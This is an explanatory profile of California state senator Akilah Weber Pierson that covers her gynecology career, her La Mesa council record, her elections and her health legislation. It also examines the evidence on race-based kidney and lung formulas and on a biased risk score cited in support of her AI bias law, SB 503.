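# Akilah Weber Pierson: physician, California legislator and author of a law on bias in health-care AI

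## Medical training, La Mesa council and election to the Legislature

Akilah Weber Pierson is an obstetrician-gynecologist and Democratic politician who represents part of San Diego and several neighboring cities in the California State Senate. She was born in San Diego in 1978. She served on the La Mesa City Council from 2018 to 2021 and in the State Assembly from 2021 to 2024, and entered the Senate in December 2024. Many of her bills concern health care, including SB 503, which deals with bias in AI systems that help clinicians make decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

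She held office as Akilah Weber until early 2025. *Akilah Weber Pierson*, a page on the election-history site JoinCalifornia, dates the name change to shortly after the 2025-26 legislative session began. Her mother, Shirley Weber, held the same Assembly seat until January 2021, so a bill from before April 2021 that lists only "Weber" is her mother's.

### Medical training and practice

Weber grew up in the Oak Park neighborhood of San Diego and earned a bachelor's degree at Xavier University of Louisiana. She received her medical degree from the University of Rochester in 2004, according to *Akilah Faizah (Weber-Lashore) Weber MD*, her entry in the physician directory Doximity. She then spent four years as a resident in obstetrics and gynecology at Cook County's public hospital in Chicago, followed by a fellowship in pediatric and adolescent gynecology at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. The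 fellowship probably fell between 2008 and 2010, since Doximity lists an Ohio license from 2008 and a Texas license from 2010.

Pediatric and adolescent gynecology is a small subspecialty that treats girls and teenagers. Rady Children's Hospital's *Gynecology* page lists conditions including malformations of the uterus and vagina present from birth, ovarian masses and disorders of puberty. Weber also treated patients in the hospital's clinic for differences of sexual development, conditions in which chromosomes, hormones or anatomy do not follow the typical male or female pattern. Her residency covered childbirth but, judging by the hospital's list, her San Diego practice mostly did not, which is relevant to the maternal-health bills of later years.

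Before working in San Diego, she was the lead gynecologist for girls and teenagers at Children's Medical Center in Dallas and an assistant professor at the city's UT Southwestern medical school. Her Rady Children's Hospital staff profile, *Akilah Weber, M.D*, also mentions a surgical trip to Addis Ababa and talks at churches on puberty and contraception. It lists two research papers, one on abnormal vaginal pH and infection with the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, and the other a protocol for a study of how stress and genital immunity after sexual trauma may affect susceptibility to HIV. Neither deals with medical software or clinicians' formulas for estimating risk.

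She received her California medical license in 2013, which suggests she moved to San Diego around then. She founded and directed the pediatric and adolescent gynecology division at Rady Children's. According to her campaign committee, Weber for CA Assembly 2022, she also led the adolescent gynecology program at UC San Diego Health and taught at the university as an assistant clinical professor.

It is unclear how much medicine she still practices. When she took her Assembly seat in April 2021, the California State Assembly (2021) described her as the division's director and said she had previously taught at the university. The California State Senate's *Biography* calls her the division's "founder and past director". The hospital's staff profile still lists her as its head, but Rady Children's Hospital's gynecology page says that she has taken on "a new role in the community", that she has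 very few appointments, and that other specialists will take referrals and follow-ups. The profile is probably out of date, and she probably gave up the directorship but kept a small practice for some time after taking office. It is unclear whether she saw any patients in 2026.

### The La Mesa City Council

La Mesa is a city of about 60,000 people just east of San Diego, with a five-member council. Weber won a seat in 2018 and became the city's first Black council member, as the La Mesa Courier (2021) noted when she left. By 2020 she was vice mayor. According to her official Senate biography, she worked to implement the city's Climate Action Plan, championed a police oversight board and a homelessness task force, and served "on the frontlines" of the response to COVID-19. Local reporting supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

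The best-supported part of Weber's council record is her work on a police oversight board. Pressure for civilian oversight had built since January 2018, when a video showed a La Mesa officer throwing a handcuffed student to the ground at Helix High School. In September 2019 the police chief proposed an 11-member citizens' panel that would receive information about policy but could not review complaints. Weber asked how this differed from existing events such as Coffee with a Cop, Clemetson reported in the La Mesa Courier. A lawyer told the council that state law left such matters to the police chief in cities like La Mesa. Weber asked whether two comparable cities with oversight bodies had ever lost a lawsuit over them, and the lawyer said no. The council then shelved the chief's plan and passed her motion for a task force to draft a stronger plan.

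The task force met once, in February 2020, before the pandemic halted its meetings. KPBS, San Diego's public broadcaster, reported that members thought they should have been able to keep meeting online. The task force resumed meeting in June, after a disputed police stop of a young Black man at a La Mesa trolley station and a protest that ended in rioting and arson. By September it had a draft ordinance, which the council approved 3-2, SDNews reported.

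Hours before that vote, the police officers' union had asked for a "meet and confer", a formal negotiation that can take half a year. The two council members in the minority, both lawyers, feared a lawsuit if the city refused. At the final vote on October 13, 2020, Weber moved to adopt the ordinance unchanged. She argued that the union had had a representative on the task force and three weeks to ask for specific changes, and Sitton quotes her as saying the late request "makes me question the motives". The motion passed 3-2 again. *La Mesa Adopts Community Police Oversight Board* (Raftery, 2020) describes a body of 11 residents with an independent auditor and only advisory powers. Weber made the motions at the start and end of the process, and the measure would have failed without her vote. Community organizers also had a claim to credit. Aeiramique Glass-Blake, who had led a protest after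 the Helix incident and later ran against Weber for the Assembly, told Voice of San Diego that she and other activists "really led the way".

Weber supported La Mesa's homelessness task force, but "championed" overstates her role. Residents had been asking for a task force before she joined the council, and she backed the idea in January 2019 as its newest member, according to *La Mesa Hears Mayor's State of City Address* (Raftery, 2019). The mayor, Mark Arapostathis, and another member, Colin Parent, wrote the proposal, which the council passed unanimously the next month. In *La Mesa Responds to Homelessness*, Baranoff (2020), the task force's chair, credits "a motivated City Council" as a whole. The task force recommended that the city put permanent housing first, and the council unanimously accepted its report in August 2020. A month later, all five council members voted to send social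 workers and mental health staff, instead of police, to non-emergency calls about homeless people.

The council adopted the climate plan before Weber became a member, in a unanimous vote on March 13, 2018 (Raftery, 2018, *La Mesa Adopts Climate Action Plan*). The statement that she "worked to implement" it is accurate but limited. In August 2019, she and the other four members voted to join a regional agency that buys clean power for residents. *La Mesa to join regional power agency* (Curlee) says the decision took little debate.

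Weber's medical and political careers overlapped most directly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The city manager took the first emergency steps, including a freeze on evictions, and the council ratified them on April 14, 2020. At that meeting, Weber questioned the decision to leave parks open, which she called "not necessarily the wisest idea at this point … from a medical standpoint". The mayor and the police chief replied that a closure would be hard to enforce. According to Clemetson, the council closed only the two parks that had fences.

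Weber had argued as a doctor at least once before, in February 2019, when the council debated rules for "granny flats", small second homes on a residential lot. She wanted to require owners to live on the property, to protect tenants from investors, and cited medicine's preference for prevention. Acevedo (2019) reports in *La Mesa Approves Granny Flat Ordinance and Creation of Citizens Committee* that the council passed the rules without the requirement, and that Weber voted for them. On these two occasions, her colleagues gave her part of what she wanted or none of it. Her main achievement on the council, the police board, had no visible link to medicine.

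In August 2020 the council had $1.8 million in federal COVID funds to divide, and the majority voted to give $1 million to businesses and $600,000 to residents for rent and utilities. Weber and Parent were outvoted. They wanted equal shares for renters and business owners, according to Gomez (2020), in *La Mesa Approves CARES Aid for Renters and Businesses*.

### Elections and the family seat

Weber left the council about halfway through a four-year term. Her mother, Shirley Weber, had given up her Assembly seat to become California's secretary of state. She succeeded Alex Padilla, whom Newsom had chosen to fill Kamala Harris's U.S. Senate seat when Harris became vice president. In the special election for the Assembly seat on April 6, 2021, Akilah Weber won 52.0 percent of the vote against four opponents, a majority that avoided a June runoff between the top two candidates. Her mother swore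 her in on April 19.

Weber won re-election in 2022. In April 2023 she announced a run for the Senate seat of Toni Atkins, who had reached her term limit (Raftery, 2023, *Colin Parent to Run for Assembly, Akilah Weber to Seek State Senate*). The figures below come from Ballotpedia's page *Akilah Weber*, and the 2024 fundraising total may be incomplete.

| Election | Seat | Weber's votes | Runner-up | Contributions to Weber |
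|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 6, 2021 (special) | Assembly, 79th district | 33,197 (52.0%) | Marco Contreras, Republican (33.4%) | $425,919 |
| November 8, 2022 | Assembly, 79th district | 67,674 (63.9%) | Corbin Sabol, Republican (36.1%) | $886,508 |
| November 5, 2024 | Senate, 39th district | 266,830 (63.0%) | Bob Divine, Republican (37.0%) | $1,515,418 |

Weber won the seat her mother had held. In a profile that spring, a Voice of San Diego reporter saw "no avoiding the power of legacy" but attributed the victory to Weber's record and campaign funds as well as her name. By March 20 she had raised $307,865, against $129,232 for Contreras. Most of her money came from medical groups and state Democrats, so her medical career helped fund her campaign.

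The family name also brought Akilah Weber opponents. Her mother, Shirley Weber, had angered police unions with a bill to tighten the rules on deadly force, although they dropped their opposition after she compromised. In 2021 a coalition of law enforcement associations backed another Democrat, Leticia Munguia, and sent voters a picture of Akilah Weber superimposed on photographs of the La Mesa riots. Akilah Weber had said she would not take police unions' money or endorsements. Shirley Weber said she had warned her daughter that she would "inherit all of my friends and all of my enemies".

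The effect of Weber's surname is hard to separate from the effects of her campaign money and council record. Her later, larger margins are little help, because by then she was a sitting legislator running against Republicans for seats Democrats already held.

She arrived in Sacramento two months after the deadline for introducing bills and began by co-authoring other members' bills. One would have paid cities to answer nonviolent calls about mental health or homelessness without police, as La Mesa had begun to do. Another would have set up a state task force on the pandemic. She also told Voice of San Diego that she planned legislation to improve maternal outcomes.

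### Committee and caucus posts

In the Assembly, Weber's committees included Health, Budget, Appropriations, and Business and Professions, according to GovBuddy's *Akilah Weber Pierson*. GovBuddy is a commercial directory, so the list deserves some caution. She also chaired a select committee on the social determinants of health, meaning conditions such as housing and income that affect health. A select committee studies a subject and takes testimony but does not decide whether bills advance. CHEAC's *Assembly Convenes Two Select Committee Hearings Related to Public Health* records that the committee held its first hearing in La Mesa.

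Weber Pierson had more influence in her first major Senate post. In 2025 she chaired the budget subcommittee on health and human services, which reviews spending on programs such as Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program for people on low incomes. The subcommittee had three members, so two votes were enough to approve an item. The California State Senate's *Subcommittee No. 3 Agenda* (2025) for June 10 covers about 280 numbered items, and the members adopted the staff recommendation on 33 of them by two votes to one. A chair runs the hearings and strongly influences the subcommittee's recommendations. But the full budget committee can change those recommendations, and legislative leaders settle the final budget with the governor, who can still cut individual items.

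She gave up that chair when the incoming Senate leader, Monique Limón, reshuffled the committees. KEYT's *State Senate Leader Monique Limón Announces Next Sessions' Committee Assignments* reports that Weber Pierson would stay on the subcommittee as an ordinary member and chair the Health Committee from February 1, 2026. The California State Senate's *Agenda* (2026) for August 27 still lists her as its chair. The committee has 11 members and hears bills on subjects including public health, mental health and health insurance. Its chair decides when a bill comes up, oversees the staff who analyze it and negotiates amendments with its author. The chair has one vote, and a bill needs six to leave the committee.

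Weber Pierson also chairs the California Legislative Black Caucus, whose members come from both houses. A caucus cannot pass or block a bill by itself, but it can choose priorities and gather votes for them. According to Bowers in *Two Black Women lawmakers shape California health policies*, Weber Pierson and Mia Bonta, who chairs the Assembly Health Committee, are the first two Black women to lead the Legislature's health committees at the same time. In March 2026 they held a joint hearing on the effects of federal health cuts in California.

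California lets legislators ask companies or unions to donate to a third party, with no limit on the amount, and requires disclosure once one source gives more than $5,000 in a year. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization that tracks these "behested" payments, ranked Weber Pierson sixth among legislators for them in 2024. In earlier years, most of the gifts paid for school supplies, Thanksgiving turkeys and scholarships. The 2025 entries are larger, and most are described only as "charitable funding". The donors include Kaiser Permanente, Sutter Health, Microsoft and the drug industry's trade group PhRMA, all of which have an interest in state health or technology policy. The payments are legal and do not go to the legislator, and nothing in the listing ties any of them to a vote.

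### How a California bill becomes law

A bill starts in its author's house. A policy committee, such as Health or Judiciary, examines what it would do, and the appropriations committee examines what it would cost the state. If both approve it, the whole house votes. Most bills need a majority of all members, which is 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members. The bill then goes through the same steps in the other house, so a senator who chairs the Senate Health Committee has no formal power over her own bill while the Assembly's committees can rewrite it.

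If the second house amends a bill, the first must agree to the changes, and sometimes a committee reviews the bill again before that vote. On August 27, 2026, days before the deadline for passing bills, Weber Pierson's committee met to hear bills by other senators, one on hearing aid coverage and one on clinics.

All this has to happen within a two-year session, the latest of which ran from December 2024 to November 30, 2026. A bill that stalls in the first year can carry over to the second as a two-year bill, but any bill that has not passed both houses by the end of the session has to start again.

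The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, and the Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The governor's deadline for bills passed at the end of the session's second year is September 30. Tefu (2026), in *'Ready to See These Bills Become Law'*, reported in mid-September that 15 of Weber Pierson's bills had reached Newsom, and on October 1 the California State Senate announced that he had signed her legislative package. CalMatters counts 38 bills that she initiated over the whole session, 23 of which passed. Once a bill becomes law, Secretary of State Shirley Weber gives it a chapter number in that year's statutes, which is why official records describe it as "chaptered". Most new laws take effect on the following January 1.

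## Bills on reproductive health, patient safety and health data

Weber Pierson has led many health-care bills, but only a few concern problems she would have seen in a gynecology clinic. The most closely related are three 2025 laws on chemicals in products for women and a 2026 law on doctors who commit sexual misconduct with patients. Her bills on childbirth, abortion and health data are less related to her San Diego practice, and she was only a co-author of some of them. Co-authorship is weak evidence of influence because she has co-authored 954 measures since 2021, compared with 135 that she led, according to the California Target Book, a reference site on state politics.

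### Chemicals in women's health products

SB 39 lets companies keep selling vaginal and vulvar products that contain boric acid, according to *Senator Weber Pierson's Legislation*, a list from her office. Gynecologists recommend boric acid suppositories for some yeast infections that return after standard treatment. But boric acid is poisonous if swallowed, and in animal studies it harms fertility and fetal development. California has banned a growing list of chemicals from cosmetics, and without an exemption, its ban on boric acid would have covered the suppositories too. Newsom signed SB 39 on October 1, 2025, according to his office's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.1.25* (2025).

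SB 236 bars companies from making or selling hair relaxers that contain certain ingredients. Relaxers straighten curly hair, and Black women are their main users. In 2022 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health found that women who often used hair straighteners had more than twice the risk of uterine cancer of women who did not. The study could not prove that the products caused the cancers. The researchers also had no information on brands or ingredients, which is a fair objection to a ban on particular chemicals. *Newsom Signs Women's Health Package and Wide Slate of Bills*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, gives the start date as 2030, which leaves manufacturers time to change their formulas. It refers to "potential bans", while the senator's office describes a plain prohibition.

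The two laws are consistent if products are judged by their benefits as well as their risks. Boric acid suppositories treat an illness, patients use them for short periods, and some infections have few good alternative treatments. A hair relaxer has no medical benefit, and many women use one every few months for years. A rule based only on an ingredient's hazards would treat the two products alike.

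SB 646 requires manufacturers to test prenatal vitamins for heavy metals and publish the results by 2027, according to Particle.news. These metals include lead, which can damage a fetus's developing brain. Women take the vitamins daily for months, so a small amount in each pill adds up. Testing and disclosure have an advantage over a ban because they keep the vitamins on sale and let buyers compare brands. But a pregnant woman who cannot interpret the results might stop taking a supplement whose folic acid helps prevent serious birth defects.

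All three bills became law in 2025. SB 39 is the closest to Weber Pierson's medical work, since one of her two listed research papers concerned abnormal vaginal pH and infection. Her specialty probably helped her see why an exemption for boric acid mattered, but this is an inference from the subject. Her office does not mention patients or clinical experience in its short descriptions of the three laws.

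### Medical licenses after sexual misconduct

SB 849 builds on AB 1636, a law that Weber Pierson wrote in 2022. Before AB 1636, a California doctor who had lost a license for sexual misconduct could ask the state medical board to give it back, usually after three years. The California Medical Association, in *Governor signs CMA bill to protect patients*, cited a published report that the board had agreed to do so in 10 of 17 cases. Consumer Watchdog reported that the association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. A sponsor proposes a bill and campaigns for it.

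Since January 1, 2023, AB 1636 has barred the board from reinstating doctors who surrendered their license or had it revoked for sexual misconduct with a patient. The ban also covers doctors convicted of certain sex crimes against patients. The board supported the bill but wanted the ban to go further, because it regarded sexual misconduct against anyone as a serious breach of a doctor's ethics.

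In 2025 the San Diego television station KGTV found doctors who held medical licenses despite AB 1636. Its report, *Doctor sexual misconduct bill introduced after Team 10 exposes loophole*, describes two in Weber Pierson's own field. An obstetrician-gynecologist who had sex with a patient regained his license within weeks of AB 1636 becoming law, and KGTV did not explain why the new ban failed to prevent this. A gynecologist convicted of felony sexual assault regained his license after completing probation. Weber Pierson told the station that both men would lose their licenses when they came up for renewal. She was mistaken, because AB 1636 restricted reinstatement and did not mention renewal.

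Her first version of SB 849, in January 2026, would have required the board to revoke the license of any doctor who had lost it over sexual misconduct with a patient and regained it on or after January 1, 2020. In a fact sheet, Weber Pierson's office justified the date by saying the state had become more forceful about sexual misconduct around then, and added that a medical license "is a privilege and not a right". The bill passed its first committee 9-0, with Weber Pierson voting in favor, and the Senate Appropriations Committee 7-0, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 849* (2026). By the board's count, it would have affected one doctor in California, the obstetrician-gynecologist in KGTV's report.

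The main objection was that the bill would undo decisions the board had already made. The board told KGTV that this could lead to costly litigation and that a court might overturn the law. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), opponents had already successfully challenged the retroactive use of a 2004 law meant to revoke the licenses of doctors who had been on the sex-offender registry at any time since 1947. The fact sheet's point about privilege only partly answers the objection, because the state may still be barred from taking away a privilege by changing the rules afterward.

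Weber Pierson accepted the objection. The version of June 24, 2026 replaced the retroactive revocations with a change the board had requested. AB 1636 had barred reinstatement for a doctor who surrendered a license "because" of misconduct. That rule was probably hard to apply, since a doctor who gives up a license before a hearing may leave the accusation unproven. Under SB 849, the board may not reinstate a doctor who surrendered a license while a formal board accusation of sexual misconduct with a patient was pending.

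The bill closes a real gap, but a doctor who surrenders a license for other reasons, such as age or the expense of a defense, could face a permanent ban over an unproven accusation. The doctor can avoid the ban by contesting the accusation. The Medical Board of California identified no opponents of the bill in August, and its supporters included the California Medical Association and the regional branch of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. The bill became law on September 27, 2026, according to Digital Democracy's *SB 849* (2026).

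The final law does not affect the doctor whose case prompted it. The senator's legislation list still describes the January version, which would have revoked his license. The final law also omits most of what the board wanted. In August the board's staff were still seeking mandatory license revocation after any finding of sexual misconduct with a patient. They also wanted a permanent ban for doctors who had to register as sex offenders, whoever the victim was.

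Marcus Friedman, of the University of San Diego's Consumer Protection Policy Center, told KGTV that the board tends to impose the mildest discipline its guidelines allow, which can mean probation, a fine or a course. Doctors who receive those penalties keep their licenses, so a law about reinstatement does not affect them. SB 849 will probably affect very few of the cases behind the 227 complaints of sexual misconduct by physicians that the board received in the 2024-25 fiscal year.

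When Weber Pierson introduced the bill, she said that articles about sexual misconduct in medicine had "brought this issue to the forefront once again". She did not trace the bill to her own practice. The fact sheet refers to patients' trust and vulnerability, which she would know well as a gynecologist, but news reporting is the better-documented cause. This time she sponsored the bill herself, rather than a medical group doing so.

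### Maternal care, sexual assault and abortion

Weber Pierson's plans for maternal-health legislation had mixed results. The table uses the California Target Book's records for the 2023-24 session.

| Bill | Subject | Her role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1701 | Black infant health and the California Perinatal Equity Initiative | Lead author | Became law |
| AB 2319 | Bias training for staff in perinatal care | Co-author | Became law |
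| AB 1895 | Maternity ward closures | Lead author | Passed both houses, did not become law |
| AB 1057 | Home visits for new and expectant parents | Lead author | Passed both houses, did not become law |
| AB 1138 | Transport to medical examinations for students after sexual assault | Lead author | Became law |
| AB 576 | Medi-Cal payment for abortion | Lead author | Passed both houses, did not become law |

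Weber Pierson led five of the bills in the table. Three of them passed both houses but did not become law, so Newsom probably vetoed them.

AB 1895 responded to the closure of maternity wards, which forces some patients to travel much further to give birth. It would have required hospitals to warn the state if they expected to have trouble keeping a maternity unit open. Wards often close because they can't pay for nurses or have too few patients. A warning doesn't fix either problem, but it gives officials time to plan. Newsom later signed a different bill, by another legislator, to address the closures. According to Particle.news, it sets up a pilot program that lets up to five rural hospitals provide standby obstetric and newborn care for up to 10 years.

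AB 1138 fits her background better. Evidence from a sexual assault degrades within days, and a student without a car may not reach a hospital with trained examiners in time. The bill addressed that obstacle. CalMatters describes better medical care for victims of domestic and sexual violence as a theme of her legislation, and her second listed research paper was about how sexual trauma affects susceptibility to HIV. It is unclear whether that research, or any patient, led her to the bill.

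The governor vetoed her only abortion bill in the table, and her successes on the issue have come as a co-author. She co-authored AB 260, signed in 2025, which protects California clinicians who provide medication abortion from state discipline. She also co-authored AB 2540, on medication abortion at public colleges' student health centers. AB 2540 appears to be the measure that LAist's *Newsom signs new protections for LGBTQ, reproductive rights* (2026) describes as offering the pills on community college campuses if the state provides funding.

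Opponents of these laws mostly object because they believe abortion ends a human life, an objection that no safeguard in a bill would resolve. They also raise medical concerns. Abortion pills do not treat an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the uterus and can be fatal, and critics argue that a clinician who never examines the patient may miss it. Some add that a campus clinic may be closed when a student has heavy bleeding at night, and that protecting providers from discipline weakens oversight.

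Supporters reply that serious complications are rare, that screening questions identify most of the patients who need an ultrasound, and that delay carries its own risks. According to the senator's office, AB 260 protects care that meets accepted medical standards, so it should not shield negligence. Evidence can help resolve the medical objections but not the moral one, which probably accounts for most of the opposition.

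### Health data and telehealth

Weber Pierson has done less on health data. She co-authored AB 254, a 2023 law that extends California's medical privacy act to information from reproductive and sexual health apps. Period-tracking apps can reveal a pregnancy or a miscarriage, but privacy laws written for hospitals and insurers did not clearly cover them. Her own privacy bill that session, AB 1011, dealt with data about social care, such as help with food or housing, and stalled in the Senate. East County Magazine's *Governor Signs 12 Bills by Assemblymember Weber Into Law* (2024) lists privacy protections for domestic violence survivors and mental health patients among her new laws that year.

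She was the lead author of AB 1241, a 2023 law on telehealth in Medi-Cal. A doctor cannot do a pelvic examination or take a swab by telephone, so a patient who starts with a remote visit may also need an in-person one. The law requires providers to have a procedure for offering that visit or referring the patient elsewhere, but they do not have to book the appointment with the other provider. This spares clinics some administrative work, though patients who struggle to arrange appointments could still go without in-person care.

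Weber Pierson's SB 679, introduced in 2025, would have required reporting by race and gender when health facilities end a physician's staff privileges, meaning the right to treat patients there. The data could show whether hospitals remove Black or female doctors more often than their colleagues. The bill did not pass the Senate.

### The 15 bills of September 2026

Of the 15 bills that the Legislature sent to Newsom in September 2026, at least five became law. Besides SB 503 and SB 849, they are:

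- SB 950, on insurance coverage for dementia. The senator's office describes it as a ban on step therapy for Alzheimer's drugs, the practice of making patients try a cheaper treatment first. LegiScan's *CA SB950* (2026) dates its enactment to September 27 and lists a Republican co-author, Laurie Davies.
- SB 869, which requires chain restaurants to mark drinks high in added sugar on their menus. The American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association rallied for it at the Capitol in April.
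- SB 1067, on annual math assessments for children from kindergarten through second grade. Both houses passed it unanimously, Tefu reported.

It is less clear whether Newsom signed the other ten. Weber Pierson's office announced on its *Press Releases* page on October 1 that he had signed her "sweeping legislative bill package", which suggests he vetoed few or none, though a legislator's press office has little reason to advertise a veto. The CalMatters total of 23 passed bills for the session does not settle the question because it includes vetoed bills. It consists of the seven that became law in 2025, the one Newsom vetoed that year and the 15 from 2026.

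Newsom vetoed SB 764, on children's meals at chain restaurants, in 2025 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026). Weber Pierson returned to the subject with SB 977, which would require those restaurants to offer at least one children's meal that meets nutrition standards. It is unclear whether Newsom approved it.

The February version of SB 945 would have made CPR training part of a course required for high school graduation. By August, the bill was only a request that a state commission consider adding CPR to the physical education framework, according to the Office of Senator Weber Pierson's *Senator Weber Pierson's Sweeping Bill Package Advances to Assembly Floor* (2026).

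Several of her other 2026 bills concerned insurance and drug costs. One of them, SB 1049, would give health-care providers 90 days to correct a claim after an insurer denies it. Doctors deal with that problem constantly, but it isn't specific to gynecology. In the August announcement, Weber Pierson presented the bills as a way of "making systems work better for Californians" and did not mention her experience as a doctor.

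## Weber Pierson's argument about bias in medical formulas and AI

Weber Pierson drew more openly on her medical background when she argued for SB 503 in an early 2026 opinion article for California Black Media, a news service for Black-owned newspapers. She wrote that, as a physician, she knows how much trust patients place in the health-care system when they are most vulnerable.

For decades, Weber Pierson writes, doctors relied on false ideas about Black patients, including that they have smaller lungs or feel less pain. Those ideas led to late diagnoses and poor treatment, which became part of the data that developers use to train medical software. The software can then repeat those mistakes for far more patients than any one doctor sees. She makes similar points about facial recognition, hiring software and lending.

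The argument is plausible, but her three main medical examples only partly support it. Two of them, a kidney formula and a lung test, are not AI. The third is biased software, but its bias came from unequal access to care and a poor design choice, not from false beliefs about Black bodies.

### The kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. According to NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute, the most common formula in the United States before 2021 was the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per deciliter of blood, it reduces to:

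estimated rate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the equation gives a score of about 18 if he is not Black and about 21 if he is. Patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at a score of 20 or below, according to OPTN, the national transplant network. The Black patient could not start until his kidneys got worse, even though his blood test was the same.

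Weber Pierson is therefore right that the formula gave Black patients a higher score "simply because they were Black", but she leaves out the reason. In the studies behind the formula, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The developers turned that average difference into a multiplier, and laboratories applied it to every Black patient, including those it did not fit.

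Weber Pierson says the practice ended in 2022, which is correct for transplants. OPTN's ban on using race in estimates of kidney function began on July 27, 2022, according to its *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Since January 2023, hospitals have also had to restore the waiting time that Black candidates lost because of those estimates.

That correction provides the best evidence of harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, reported that more than 21,000 Black candidates got back a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. The usual wait is three to five years. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off. Transplants were increasing overall in the same period, so the policy may not explain the whole rise.

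The 21,000 figure probably undercounts the people affected, because some hospitals could not find old laboratory results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one center where 274 Black patients were eligible for a correction, but only 109 received one and 104 lacked the necessary records. The 21,000 figure also omits people who never reached the waiting list. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* links the old equations to late referrals to kidney specialists, as Weber Pierson does.

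Even so, her statement that the formula "harmed millions of Black patients" is hard to support. The formula changed the score of every Black adult whose laboratory used it, but most would have received the same diagnosis without the race adjustment. Its developers estimated that a new version without race would raise the number of Black adults counted as having chronic kidney disease from about 4.6 million to 5.2 million.

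The developers published that version in 2021 and compared several options with directly measured kidney function. The table shows each option's median error, in milliliters per minute for a standard body size.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
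| 2021 equation without race, plus cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier made the estimates for Black patients less accurate. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because a doctor might withhold a drug the patient could safely take. Refitting the creatinine equation spreads the error across both groups. It gives the man in the example a score of about 19, so he can join the transplant waiting list. The best option for Black patients was to add a second blood marker, cystatin C, which varies less with race than creatinine does.

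### Lung function tests

In the most common lung test, a patient blows into a machine that measures how much air comes out in one second. The laboratory compares the result with the expected value for someone of the same age, sex and height. For decades, most laboratories used lower expected values for Black patients.

Lovinsky-Desir, in *ATS Statement on the Use of Race and Ethnicity*, gives the example of a 47-year-old woman who blows out 2.0 liters. Her lower limit of normal is 1.93 liters in the equation for African Americans and 2.31 liters in the equation for White patients, so her result is normal by the first equation and abnormal by the second.

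Weber Pierson writes that medicine did not broadly reverse this practice until 2021. That date is about two years too early. The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung doctors, held a workshop on the question in 2021 that ended without a consensus. According to *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), the society recommended a single equation for all patients only in 2023, after new studies appeared.

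She also says the practice lacked scientific justification, which is partly right. Its history is openly racist. Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery plantation doctor, measured lung capacity by race in the 19th century and claimed a 20 percent "deficiency" in Black people. But later studies found lower average readings in some groups even after accounting for age, sex and height. The dispute is about the cause. If pollution, poverty or childhood illness explains much of the gap, a lower standard for Black patients counts preventable damage as normal.

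Some regulators adopted the adjustment to protect Black workers. As Bhakta and colleagues recount, a 1978 federal standard on cotton dust proposed a 15 percent correction so that employers would not reject healthy Black applicants over their lung tests. The same risk exists now that the correction is being dropped. An abnormal result can lead to earlier treatment, but it can also keep a patient from getting a job, an insurance policy or an operation.

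It is still uncertain whether the newly abnormal results are correct. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both sets of equations to old tests from a Boston hospital. The race-neutral equations moved 190 of 988 Black patients (19 percent) from normal to abnormal on at least one measure, and 15 percent of White patients from abnormal to normal.

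If the reclassified Black patients had undetected disease, their lung function should have declined faster than that of healthy patients. The volume they could blow out in one second fell by 2.06 percent a year, compared with 1.59 percent for Black patients who were normal by both equations. This difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant, and a second measure of lung function did not show the same pattern.

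### Spending as a measure of need

The software example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study of a commercial risk score by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. Hospitals used the score to choose patients for a program that offered extra nursing and appointments. The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically.

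At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The score predicted health-care costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

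In May 2025, Obermeyer told California legislators that Black, poor, rural and less educated patients often go without care they need, so they cost less without being healthier (Harvey, 2025). Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the costs themselves reflected unequal care. Removing race would not have helped either, since the score did not use it.

Weber Pierson describes this mechanism correctly, but she presents it as happening "in real time", when the data are more than a decade old. Her office made a worse mistake in its fact sheet, *SB 503*, by calling the company behind the score a "major LLM manufacturer". Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The risk score was a much simpler statistical tool from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

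### Better links between old errors and new software

The same fact sheet includes a study that fits her argument better than anything in the article. In 2023, researchers asked four commercial language models medical questions, including how to calculate kidney function and lung capacity. All four sometimes gave outdated race-based answers. The models had learned old medical ideas from text and repeated them to new users, which is what she warns about. Those models are now long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

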